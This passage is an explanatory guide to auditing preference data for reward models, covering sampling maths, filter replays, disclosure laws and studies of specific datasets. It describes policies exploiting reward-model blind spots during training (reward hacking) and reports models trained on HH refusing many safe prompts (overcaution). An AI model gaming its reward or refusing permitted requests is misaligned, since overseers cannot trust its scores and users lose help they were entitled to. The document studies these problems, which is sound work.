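The preferred responses in the new pairs had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the selection step shared that model's blind spots. A stronger test would have had psychologists choose the preferred responses from those the policy produced late in training. Until someone runs that test, the experiment is evidence against repairs that rely on the reward model's scores, and weaker evidence against repairs that rely on new human labels.

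Longer conversations didn't prevent exploitation either. The researchers let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient so that the reward model could detect phrases repeated across replies. Benchmark scores still rose and then fell, and some of the same exploits returned.

Dynalize can also penalize a flaw only after it has appeared, and only if it is common enough to notice. If one response in 1,000 contains a flaw, the chance of seeing it twice in a sample of 32 is about 0.05 percent, and the chance of that happening in at least one of the 40 samples in a full run is roughly 2 percent. The method therefore suits flaws that spread through most of the output. A developer needs targeted prompts and a separate safety test to catch rare but dangerous responses.

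### Why higher accuracy doesn't prevent later exploitation

Accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicts exploitation, as the two counselling reward models showed. If a blind spot affects 0.5 percent of the test responses, only about 1 percent of randomly formed pairs contain an affected response. Fixing the blind spot can therefore raise accuracy by at most about 1 point, even if an optimized policy would have produced such responses most of the time.

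*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the final policy's performance. The researchers made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful for telling a badly damaged reward model from a good one, but less useful for choosing between two filters, which usually produce reward models of similar accuracy.

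Reward model accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared average responses with poor ones, and for PPO, which moves the policy further, when it compared excellent responses with average ones. A reward model can pass an easy test by recognizing bad answers and still misjudge the good-looking answers that the policy writes late in training. The paper also found that using more responses per prompt made the test more predictive, even with the same annotation budget. All ten reward models differed only in artificial label flips, so the correlations may be different for filters that change which subjects or biases remain in real data.

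Even perfect accuracy is not enough for efficient training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, consider a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. Policy updates depend on differences between scores, so the policy barely changes. They prove that the time needed for a given increase in reward grows at least in proportion to:

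(average variance of the reward across the policy's responses)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can therefore produce a better policy in the same number of steps. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. In some of them, training on a proxy reward model gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores varied more.

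Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A filter that keeps only the clearest pairs might produce a reward model that scores a refusal far above a dangerous procedure but gives similar scores to ten different refusals. For a safety-trained policy that nearly always refuses, the variance would be low, and training would hardly improve how it refuses. The same reward model could work well for a policy that still writes dangerous procedures. Before training, developers can estimate the variance with little compute by scoring a few dozen of the starting policy's responses to each prompt. They should first put the scores on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

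The theorem covers only the speed of learning, and Razin and colleagues still expect a less accurate reward model to be easier to exploit. If filtering lowers the variance, the policy changes less in each step, so gold reward may peak later in the run. This can make the reward model look harder to exploit when it isn't. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence helps to distinguish slower learning from real resistance to exploitation.

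## What an auditor of preference data can ask for

A developer may describe its safety training data as "carefully curated". This could mean that two experts reviewed every pair, or only that the data went through a single automatic filter, which may have removed half the pairs on self-harm. Before an auditor can test anything, the developer has to replace the phrase with claims that can be checked against records.

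### Turning "carefully curated" into claims

The claims in this table are invented, but they show how specific a claim has to be.

| Question | Testable claim | Record that would support it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who labelled the pairs? | 140 annotators from two vendors made all the labels | Vendor contracts, and an annotator code on every label | Documents, full data |
| Under which instructions? | From March, annotators ranked harmlessness separately from helpfulness | Every version of the instructions, with dates of use | Documents |
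| What did machines write? | People wrote all the prompts, and a language model made 30% of the labels | The source of each prompt, response and label | Samples for an estimate, full data for a count |
| Which rules removed which pairs? | The filter removed 12% of pairs, and at most 15% on any subject | The filter's code and settings, and the removed pairs | Full data, including removed pairs |
| What did quality checks find? | Second annotators agreed with 78% of labels in a random sample of 2,000 pairs | Both sets of labels, and the method of selection | Documents, samples |
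| Which version trained which model? | Version 4 trained the reward model behind the released policy | Training settings and logs that identify the dataset file | Training logs |

An auditor should ask for the machine-written share of prompts, responses and labels separately. Language models usually write both responses in a pair, so a single figure such as "30 percent machine-written" is unclear unless the developer specifies what it covers. The auditor should also ask which model wrote the responses. Lambert explains that developers try to collect comparisons of responses from their own recent models, because models write differently. If the responses come from someone else's model, poor responses are more likely to win by chance.

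Developers can easily understate how many pairs they removed, because removal often starts before any filter runs. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with developers expecting to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A developer that discarded the first two weeks entirely could still truthfully report that its filter removed 5 percent of the pairs. The auditor therefore needs a count at every stage. If the vendor delivered 60,000 pairs, the developer discarded 8,000 from early batches and the filter removed another 5,000, then 47,000 should have reached training. If the training log lists 50,000, the developer needs to explain the extra 3,000.

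An invoice for expert labels is evidence that a developer paid for them, but only a training record can connect those labels to a model. Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reach the final model. Vendors' statements are also weak evidence. According to Lambert, some vendors have failed to deliver data as contracted until the customer threatened action, and others have listed as customers companies that never worked with them.

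To assess a claim about quality checks, an auditor also needs to know how the developer chose the pairs. Agreement of 78 percent on a random sample would imply, by the formula for two annotators, that about 13 percent of labels are wrong. The same figure from pairs that had already passed the filter would not measure the errors in the removed pairs, and it would probably make the raw data look more accurate than it is.

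### Levels of access

A **public summary** lets anyone compare a developer's statements about one model with its statements about the next. It doesn't include the evidence needed to check those statements, so an auditor can find contradictions but can't confirm that the statements are true.

**Internal documents**, such as contracts, instructions and quality reports, show what the developer told people to do. Their dates are important because annotators could not have used instructions that the developer wrote or revised after labelling ended. Documents can't show whether annotators followed the instructions.

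An auditor can ask to draw samples of the preference data. If the developer picks the examples instead, it can leave out the bad ones. A random sample of 300 pairs still has about a 74 percent chance of missing a defect that affects one pair in 1,000, so the auditor may need extra samples from rare subjects.

With the **full data**, the auditor can search for every pair on a subject, count labels by annotator and rerun the filter. For most claims about curation, the data must include the removed pairs and the original labels of relabelled ones, because the auditor can't tell from the final training set alone what a filter deleted.

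**Training logs** connect the data to a model. They should record which file the training run used, how many examples it included, how often they were repeated and which reward model scored the policy. Without logs, an auditor who has the full data may be inspecting a clean dataset that was never used for training. Logs can be edited, so stronger evidence of the connection relies on cryptographic records made during training.

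These levels don't require the developer to hand over copies. An auditor can read documents in the developer's office, or send code to run on the developer's computers and receive only the counts.

### What developers disclose now

As of 2026, Lambert still knows of no open model with fully open human preference data and collection methods, and nobody outside the developers knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models. An auditor therefore can't use public information to answer even the third question in the table for the systems people use most. This is partly because vendors' default contract terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data.

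The best public records come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert names as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), contains ratings of single responses. The paper names the vendor, Scale AI, and reports about 200 US-based annotators. An appendix gives their instructions, which define each quality and rating level. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and 37,120 samples remained after filtering. An outsider can use this to answer much of the first two questions. To judge the filter, an auditor would also need the rejected annotations and the reason for each rejection.

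A sample count can be enough to raise doubt about which version of a dataset was used. The 2026 paper that applied Cleanlab to five datasets lists 28,264 samples from HelpSteer, 8,856 fewer than the release. The researchers may have held the rest back for testing or filtered them out, and an auditor would need a record to know which.

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also wrote down why they preferred a response. The researchers had a language model sort these justifications by the factors they mentioned. About 90 percent cited factors close to the qualities in the instructions, while 5.9 percent mentioned style and 1.4 percent mentioned features the researchers class as sycophantic. The researchers take this as a sign that the instructions kept annotators focused on substance. The justifications are useful to an auditor, but they are weak evidence against bias, because an annotator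 who prefers a response for its length may sincerely write that it is more complete.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators per sample and includes its guidelines in an appendix. The guidelines tell annotators to penalize answers in the wrong language and to consider whether code has enough comments. An auditor who hadn't read them might mistake a preference for commented code, which annotators were instructed to consider, for a bias toward longer answers.

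The paper also states the rule for combining the scores, which is to average the three that agree most and round to the nearest whole number. Suppose five annotators use a scale from −3, a strong preference for the first response, to 3, a strong preference for the second, and their scores are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The average of all five is 0, a tie. The three closest scores average 1.67, so the dataset records a 2, a clear preference for the second response. The rule protects against careless annotators, but it also removes the kind of disagreement that minority views produce. An auditor needs the individual scores to tell how often this happened.

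Published pairs are useful to an auditor even without good documentation. A summary that gave only the number of pairs and the source of the labels would not have revealed the harmful "chosen" responses in HH.

### What the law requires

The main laws were written to address copyright, personal data or catastrophic risk, and they mostly affect preference data indirectly. None of the provisions in this table mentions preference labels or instructions to annotators.

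| Provision | Dates | What it requires about preference data | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | New models since 2 August 2025, older ones by 2 August 2027 | A description of human-labelled data, and information on models used for AI feedback | The public |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | The same | Provenance of training data and methods of curation | Authorities, on request |
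| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Sources, types of labels, any cleaning, dates | The public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Nothing specific | The auditor, with a redacted report for the state and the public |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Nothing specific | The developer that commissions the audit |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that this covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Preference data are therefore clearly in scope, but they can fall under several headings:

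- Datasets that the provider paid people to label, and human data used in reinforcement learning, belong under "other sources". The provider describes them in its own words.
- AI feedback belongs under synthetic data. The provider names the general-purpose models it used if they are on the market, and gives information about any others.
- For data from users' interactions with the model, the provider answers yes or no. Thumbs-up ratings like those behind the GPT-4o update would presumably count.
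- Private datasets from third parties need names only if they are publicly known.

The template doesn't require providers to report the exact mix of sources, and it counts a filtered version of a dataset as the same dataset. Its section on removing illegal content explicitly leaves out data selection practices, and its section on synthetic data excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data. A provider that used a language model to label pairs from scratch would have to report it as AI feedback, but one that used the same model to correct human labels might regard that as cleaning, even though it matters just as much to an auditor.

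Preference datasets are also so small that they rarely reach the template's size thresholds. For example, 100,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each total 100 million tokens, which is 0.001 percent of the data for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data used for that type of content. Below that, a general description is enough. With a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 30 billion tokens, far more than HH contains. HH could exceed the threshold when a company modifies an existing model and becomes the provider of the new one, because the company's summary covers only the data it added.

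The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may verify whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether specific content was used in training.

Article 53's second duty, which is closer to an audit of curation, requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover, among other things, the type and provenance of training data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained and selected them, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. A regulator could reasonably use this to ask for filtering rules and removal counts. An independent auditor has no such right, and providers of free and open-source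 models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

#### California's disclosure law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data online. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that the definition of "training" includes fine-tuning, testing and validation. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "datasets" as covering any item used to train the system, which would include preference pairs.

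Several of the disclosures that AB 2013 requires would help an auditor. The developer must state the sources or owners of the data, the period of collection, the date of first use, whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, and, for labelled datasets, the types of labels. An auditor can compare the dates with contracts and training logs. But a description as vague as "human preference labels, filtered to improve quality" might well satisfy the requirements on labels and cleaning. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law asks for a "high-level summary" without defining "high-level", and that it has no compliance mechanism.

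#### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check that it complies with the act's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

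The law counts computing power used for reinforcement learning toward the threshold that defines a frontier model, but doesn't include reinforcement learning among the subjects of the audit. The published transparency report, which may be part of a system card, has to state things like the model's languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to describe training data.

Whether an auditor can examine preference data therefore depends largely on what the developer has written in its framework. If the developer states in its framework that safety training reduces the risk of the model helping with biological weapons, and that experts review every preference pair on the subject, the auditor has a claim to check. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which here should include the review records and a sample of pairs. If the framework mentions only tests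 of the finished model, the developer can argue that the preference data are irrelevant. The law thus gives developers some incentive to keep their frameworks vague about data.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to two state offices. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years after that, but that no state body has an explicit right to that version. The state could therefore have trouble judging an audit whose important findings concern confidential data.

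California's AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither this law nor its companion, SB 813, requires developers to be audited. The text published as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. That definition would appear to include an audit of how a developer prepares its AB 2013 disclosures, but not a study of a public preference dataset that a research team does on its own initiative.

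The most useful rule in AB 1405 for preference data requires the audit report to list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, along with material gaps in the evidence or access. An auditor who saw the training set but not the removed pairs would have to say so. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, so a vendor that designed the filter could not audit it.

An executive order of 18 September moved the opening of the state's auditor registry forward to 2027. It also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies. On-site auditors could observe how a developer collects and filters data, instead of reconstructing the process later from documents.

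### Reasons to withhold data and reasons to grant access

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, but each reason rules out less access than it may seem to.

Annotators have a right to privacy. A label's timestamp, the annotator's region and a rare language can together identify one person, and a written justification may reveal political or religious views. The auditor needs to know which labels came from the same person, for example to find someone who always picks the first response, but a random code in place of a name is enough. Groups of only a few people remain identifiable even with codes, so it is safer to analyze their data on the developer's computers and release only totals.

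Trade secrets are harder to deal with because a competitor could learn from the instructions and filtering rules what behaviour the developer wants and which data it considers useless. xAI has challenged AB 2013 partly on trade-secret grounds. According to the entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, legal commentators replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied, which suggests that the law doesn't force developers to reveal sensitive details. The reply is convincing for AB 2013, but it also shows how little a high-level summary contains, and it doesn't help with an audit that needs the actual rules.

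Illinois protects developers' secrets by letting them restrict the auditor, who may have to work on the premises and may not be allowed to take notes or copies. These restrictions make the audit harder to verify, since nobody else can repeat the analysis. They could also conflict with California's requirement that registered auditors keep the evidence for their conclusions for at least ten years. An auditor who works under both laws should settle who will store the evidence and how a regulator could get access to it before starting the audit.

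Harmful prompts pose a more direct danger. Safety datasets contain responses that the model is supposed to avoid, such as a procedure for making methamphetamine. Early datasets such as HH and BeaverTails came from weak models, so publishing them carried limited risk. Publishing a current model's detailed answer about a biological weapon would be riskier. This is a strong argument against publication but only a weak one against a confidential audit, because a few vetted specialists could read the most dangerous pairs on site while other auditors work with the rest.

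Vendor contracts are the easiest obstacle to remove, but only before the developer signs them. The developer can ask for a clause that permits confidential audits, which the vendor has less reason to refuse than a public release of the data.

Auditors have good evidence that stated provenance is unreliable even when nobody is hiding anything. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Data Provenance for AI* traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted over 68 percent of licences and had error rates of more than 50 percent. Licences are simpler to record than filtering decisions, so a developer's undocumented account of its curation deserves at least as much doubt. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry can't be left to assess itself.

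When a developer refuses one level of access, the auditor can still report on a narrower claim. An auditor who sees the final training set but not the removed pairs can confirm that the set contains 250 pairs on self-harm, but not that the developer filtered pairs on that subject fairly. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm at most that the developer had a written procedure for removing pairs.

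## Checking the contents and curation of a dataset

Take again the developer that received 60,000 preference pairs, discarded 8,000 from early batches, filtered 5,000 out of the other 52,000 and trained on the remaining 47,000. It states that about a quarter of the labels it kept are wrong, and that the filter removed only pairs whose labels a language model disputed. An auditor with access to the raw data can check both claims in five steps:

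1. Draw a random sample that includes extra pairs on rare subjects.
2. Have qualified people label the sample again under the original instructions, without seeing the recorded labels.
3. Correct the result for these people's own mistakes.
4. Rerun the stated filter on the raw data and compare its removals with the developer's.
5. Relabel samples of the removed pairs as well, and compare their error rate with that of the kept pairs.

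### How many pairs to sample

To estimate a share p of wrong labels within a margin m at 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs about this many random pairs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an error rate of 25 percent and a margin of 3 points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0009, or about 800 pairs. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so a sample of 800 works about as well for a dataset of a million pairs as for one of 47,000.

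A claim that a defect never occurs needs a different calculation. If 1 percent of pairs have the defect, the chance that a random sample of 300 pairs includes none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An auditor who finds no defects in 300 pairs can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. In a dataset of 47,000 pairs, up to about 470 could still have the defect. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every defect. An auditor who misses half of them can only rule out rates above about 2 percent.

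A simple random sample also includes too few pairs on rare subjects to assess them well. If 500 of the 47,000 pairs concern self-harm, a sample of 800 will include only about eight or nine of them. The auditor can instead sample each subject separately and weight its results by the number of pairs on that subject in the full dataset.

### Relabelling and correcting for the auditor's errors

The auditor should use the original instructions, shuffle the order of the two responses, and hide the recorded label and the filter's decision.

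*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives a reason to hide the recorded label from auditors. In its experiment, 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with a language model's suggestion in view. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of their labels moved towards the model's. Auditors who can see the recorded label will probably defer to it similarly, which would make the dataset look cleaner than it is.

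The auditor's own labels contain mistakes too. If a share e of the original labels and a share f of the auditor's labels are wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the two disagree on a share d of the pairs:

d = e + f − 2ef, so e = (d − f) / (1 − 2f)

If an auditor disagrees with 30 percent of the original labels and has a 10 percent error rate, the original error rate is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25 percent. To estimate the auditor error rate, the auditor can have two people relabel some of the pairs independently. If they agree on 82 percent, each is wrong about 10 percent of the time.

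The correction widens the margin. With 800 pairs and 30 percent disagreement, the corrected rate has a margin of 4 points, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,400 pairs. This is how the results might look for the 47,000 pairs in the example:

| Subject | Pairs kept | Pairs sampled | Disagreement | Corrected error rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 45,000 | 400 | 30% | 25% | 6 points |
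| Weapons | 1,500 | 200 | 34% | 30% | 8 points |
| Self-harm | 500 | 200 | 42% | 40% | 9 points |

The weighted average is 25 percent, with a margin of about 5 points. This is consistent with the developer's claim, but the labels on self-harm are clearly worse than average. The auditor should also measure f on each subject, since people make more mistakes on difficult material. If f is 20 percent on self-harm, the corrected rate there is 37 percent.

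The assumption that the auditor and the annotators err independently matters more than the sample size. With the same 30 percent disagreement and 10 percent auditor error, the original error rate is 20 percent if they never err on the same pair, and 40 percent if the annotators also got wrong every pair the auditor did. The rate will be closer to 40 percent if the same long, confident answers persuade them both. It helps to use auditors with different training from the annotators, such as clinicians for pairs on self-harm, and to let them mark a pair as too close to call, so that differences of taste don't count as errors.

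A reward model can replace the relabellers on a first pass. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored every pair in five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot.

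The reward model also makes mistakes, so these figures are not label error rates. If it disagrees with 25 percent of labels, the formula gives a label error rate of 19 percent when the reward model is wrong on 10 percent of pairs, and 8 percent when it is wrong on 20 percent. Its training data was a mixture of preference datasets, so an auditor who uses the model should check that the mixture did not include the dataset under audit.

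### Replaying the filter

To rerun a filter, the auditor needs its code and settings, the exact version of any model it uses, and the data from before filtering. A rule with a fixed threshold will remove nothing from the final training set, because every pair there has already passed it, and this result will appear to confirm the developer's account.

The replay should produce the same list of removed pairs, not only the same number. If a language model makes the decisions, they can vary between runs, so the auditor runs the filter twice to measure the variation. Suppose each run removes about 4,500 pairs and the two runs share 98 percent of these, but the developer removed 5,000 pairs, of which only 4,400 appear in the auditor's lists. Random variation can't explain the other 600.

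The next step is to check what those 600 pairs have in common. If 450 of them concern self-harm, someone probably applied a rule that the developer hasn't mentioned, such as a list of forbidden words. If they are spread evenly across subjects, a change in the language model's version is the more likely cause. In either case, the claim that the filter removed only disputed pairs is false as stated.

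Some filters can't be replayed exactly. Methods that train several reward models give slightly different results each time, and a company may have retired the language model that made the decisions. Developers can avoid the need to replay a filter by storing each pair's score when it runs. Djuhera and colleagues published their annotations for all five datasets along with UltraMix, a mixture of pairs selected from those datasets by task, prompt quality and reward. An outsider can therefore compare the pairs they chose with the ones they left out. UltraMix is 30 percent smaller than the best of the five datasets, but models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

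After the replay, the auditor compares the removed pairs with the kept ones. Counting removals by subject requires no sampling, but estimating the errors among the removed pairs requires another round of relabelling:

| Subject | Pairs before filtering | Removed | Share removed | Wrong labels among removed | Wrong labels among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 49,300 | 4,300 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
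| Weapons | 1,700 | 200 | 12% | 55% | 30% |
| Self-harm | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 38% | 40% |

The filter worked as intended on common subjects, where the removed labels were wrong far more often than the kept ones. But the removed pairs on self-harm were about as good as the kept ones, so the developer halved the self-harm data without improving its quality.

The same comparison can show whether the filter strengthened a length bias or removed one annotator group's labels more often than another's. For example, the filter may have strengthened a length bias if annotators preferred the shorter response in 70 percent of the removed pairs but only 40 percent of the kept ones.

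### Two audits of public data

Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of HH shows the value and limits of careful reading. They first read 400 conversations to settle their categories, then applied these to a random sample and judged 43.7 percent of its chosen responses harmful.

The sampling margin on that figure is only about 1.5 points, but the researchers labelled each conversation once, so their own error rate is unknown and cannot be corrected for. They also judged each chosen response without comparing it to the rejected one. The 43.7 percent is therefore about how often the dataset shows a model a good response to a harmful request, not how often its labels are wrong. An audit of safety data needs both this figure and an estimate of label errors.

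The researchers also examined the prompts. Anthropic had deliberately left harm undefined to get a wider range of attempts, and some annotators wrote about violent crime while others asked what they could spell with alphabet soup. The dataset does not record how severe each case is. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, and words such as "old" and "young" in the helpful part.

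To find out whether this imbalance affects behaviour, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models with DPO. They used the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. Each cell gives the share of safe prompts that the model refused, followed by the share of unsafe ones:

| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
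|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made the models refuse many unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. The GPT-2 model refused 92 percent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30 percent of those that mentioned young people. This is strong evidence that the imbalance in the data carried over to the model.

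The effect of removing the identity terms is less certain. Two of the three models then refused fewer safe prompts, but all three also refused fewer unsafe ones. The researchers had no control version with the same number of randomly deleted pairs, so part of the change may come from having less safety data. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would count apologies for not understanding the question, and they did notice such replies. The refusal rates for unsafe prompts may therefore overstate how much safer the models became.

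In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted preference data by the human values they express, using a list of seven values drawn from philosophy and ethics journals. In a trial, five researchers labelled the same 200 texts and reached an agreement of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. They then labelled 6,501 texts from HH. About 37 percent of these were mainly about finding practical information, 31 percent about knowledge for its own sake, and only 3 percent about justice and rights.

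They trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to HH, to OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and to Alpaca GPT-4, a set of answers written by GPT-4. People checked 500 of its results and found 84 percent correct. Information and knowledge dominated all three datasets, while justice and rights accounted for 1.8 percent of HH and less than 0.2 percent of the others.

These results describe what the conversations are about but don't show what the labels reward. In HH, knowledge accounted for 33.8 percent of the chosen texts and 33.7 percent of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76 percent of each. Reversing every label in the dataset would hardly change the audit's results. For WebGPT, the team classified the first answer in each pair whether or not annotators had preferred it. The classifier's input was also limited to 128 tokens, which in a long conversation may leave out the final response,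 the only part where the chosen and rejected versions differ.

Obi and colleagues' method is still useful for finding gaps. A reward model can't learn much about rights from a dataset with almost no conversations about them, however accurate the labels are. But an auditor who wants to know which behaviour the annotators favoured has to compare the two responses in each pair.

### Describing what the labels reward

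Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, make that comparison automatically. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a complex input into features, of which only a few are active at once. The method has four steps:

1. Convert both responses in each pair into vectors and subtract one from the other.
2. Train the autoencoder to describe each difference with about 4 of 32 possible features.
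3. Have a language model put each feature into words after comparing five pairs in which it is strong. Discard descriptions that don't match the feature on other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same.

The team analysed seven datasets. LMArena, in this table, is a website where the public votes on answers from anonymous chatbots, and Community Alignment contains conversations about people's values:

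| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

HH and LMArena thus contain opposite preferences about refusals. A developer who mixes them without knowing this would train the reward model on contradictory labels. When the researchers read the LMArena pairs behind this feature, they found that voters had often preferred toxic content to a correct refusal.

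They then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer in 8.9 percent of the safety tests on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 percent. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed reached 46.2 percent, and its other scores were about the same. An auditor can therefore use the features to find the pairs that cause a problem. However, reversing those pairs' labels changes policy rather than correcting errors, because the voters probably meant what they chose.

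The descriptions are a starting point for reading the pairs. The pairs behind the sustainability result suggest that responses lost because they brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. Hostility to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

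The features also leave much unexplained, providing only about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers because the vectors are unlikely to capture correctness. With only 32 features per dataset, a defect in one pair out of 200 is unlikely to get its own feature.

An auditor who already suspects a particular bias can test for it more directly. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which response in a pair shows more of a given trait, such as confidence, and compares its answers with the annotators' choices. Suppose one response is clearly wordier in 80 percent of pairs, and annotators choose it in 70 percent of those. Agreement beyond chance is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying this by 0.8, the share of pairs where one response is clearly wordier,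 gives a strength of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1.

On 10,000 conversations from the MultiPref dataset, the strength for wordiness was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets from ordinary annotators, and 0.38 in GPT-4's labels. The order was similar for formatting and formal language. Experts thus seem somewhat less influenced by style, so an auditor can use a trait profile as a weak test of a claim that experts made the labels. The profile can hardly distinguish ordinary annotators from GPT-4, however, because their figures are so close.

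*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead uses language models to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which is the most readable kind of summary. But in Movva and colleagues' comparison, this method identified fewer statistically significant preferences than theirs and missed the preference against refusals on LMArena. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a reassuring list as evidence that the dataset contains no other preferences.

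### Machine-made labels presented as human ones

Annotators have a financial incentive to let a language model do their work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to summarize texts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated around 30 percent, and found that asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that such measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

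These estimates come from writing tasks and may not apply to preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, which lowers the incentive to cheat. But reading two long answers properly still takes effort, and if an annotator pastes them into a chatbot instead, the dataset records only the choice, so there is no text for a machine-writing detector to analyse.

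Machine-made labels can also make a dataset look more accurate in an audit than it is. Suppose people and a language model are each right 85 percent of the time, and both the original annotators and the auditor's relabellers secretly take 40 percent of their labels from that model. The two groups then agree on 79 percent of pairs instead of 74.5 percent, and the error rate inferred from their agreement is 12 percent instead of the true 15 percent. The auditor should therefore have the relabelling done on supervised computers.

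Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that uses only the labels. It measures whether two annotators' answers are related beyond what a language model's answers can explain. For example, a model might prefer response A in 1,000 pairs, although people would prefer B in 200 of them. Two annotators who read the responses and are right 85 percent of the time would each choose B in 29 percent of these pairs. Both would choose B in about 16 percent of pairs, rather than the 8 percent expected if their answers were unrelated, because they notice the same mistakes by the model. An annotator who copies the model and occasionally clicks B at random would match other annotators on B no more often than chance predicts.

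The researchers prove that the test works under certain conditions and report that it reliably detected low-effort cheating on real crowdsourced data. The test requires many pairs to have at least two labels each, which the auditor's relabelling can provide. It also requires labels from the model that the annotators used, or from one that makes similar mistakes. Two annotators who copy a different model will agree with each other and may look honest. Someone who follows the model's suggestions but corrects the obvious errors is even harder to detect.

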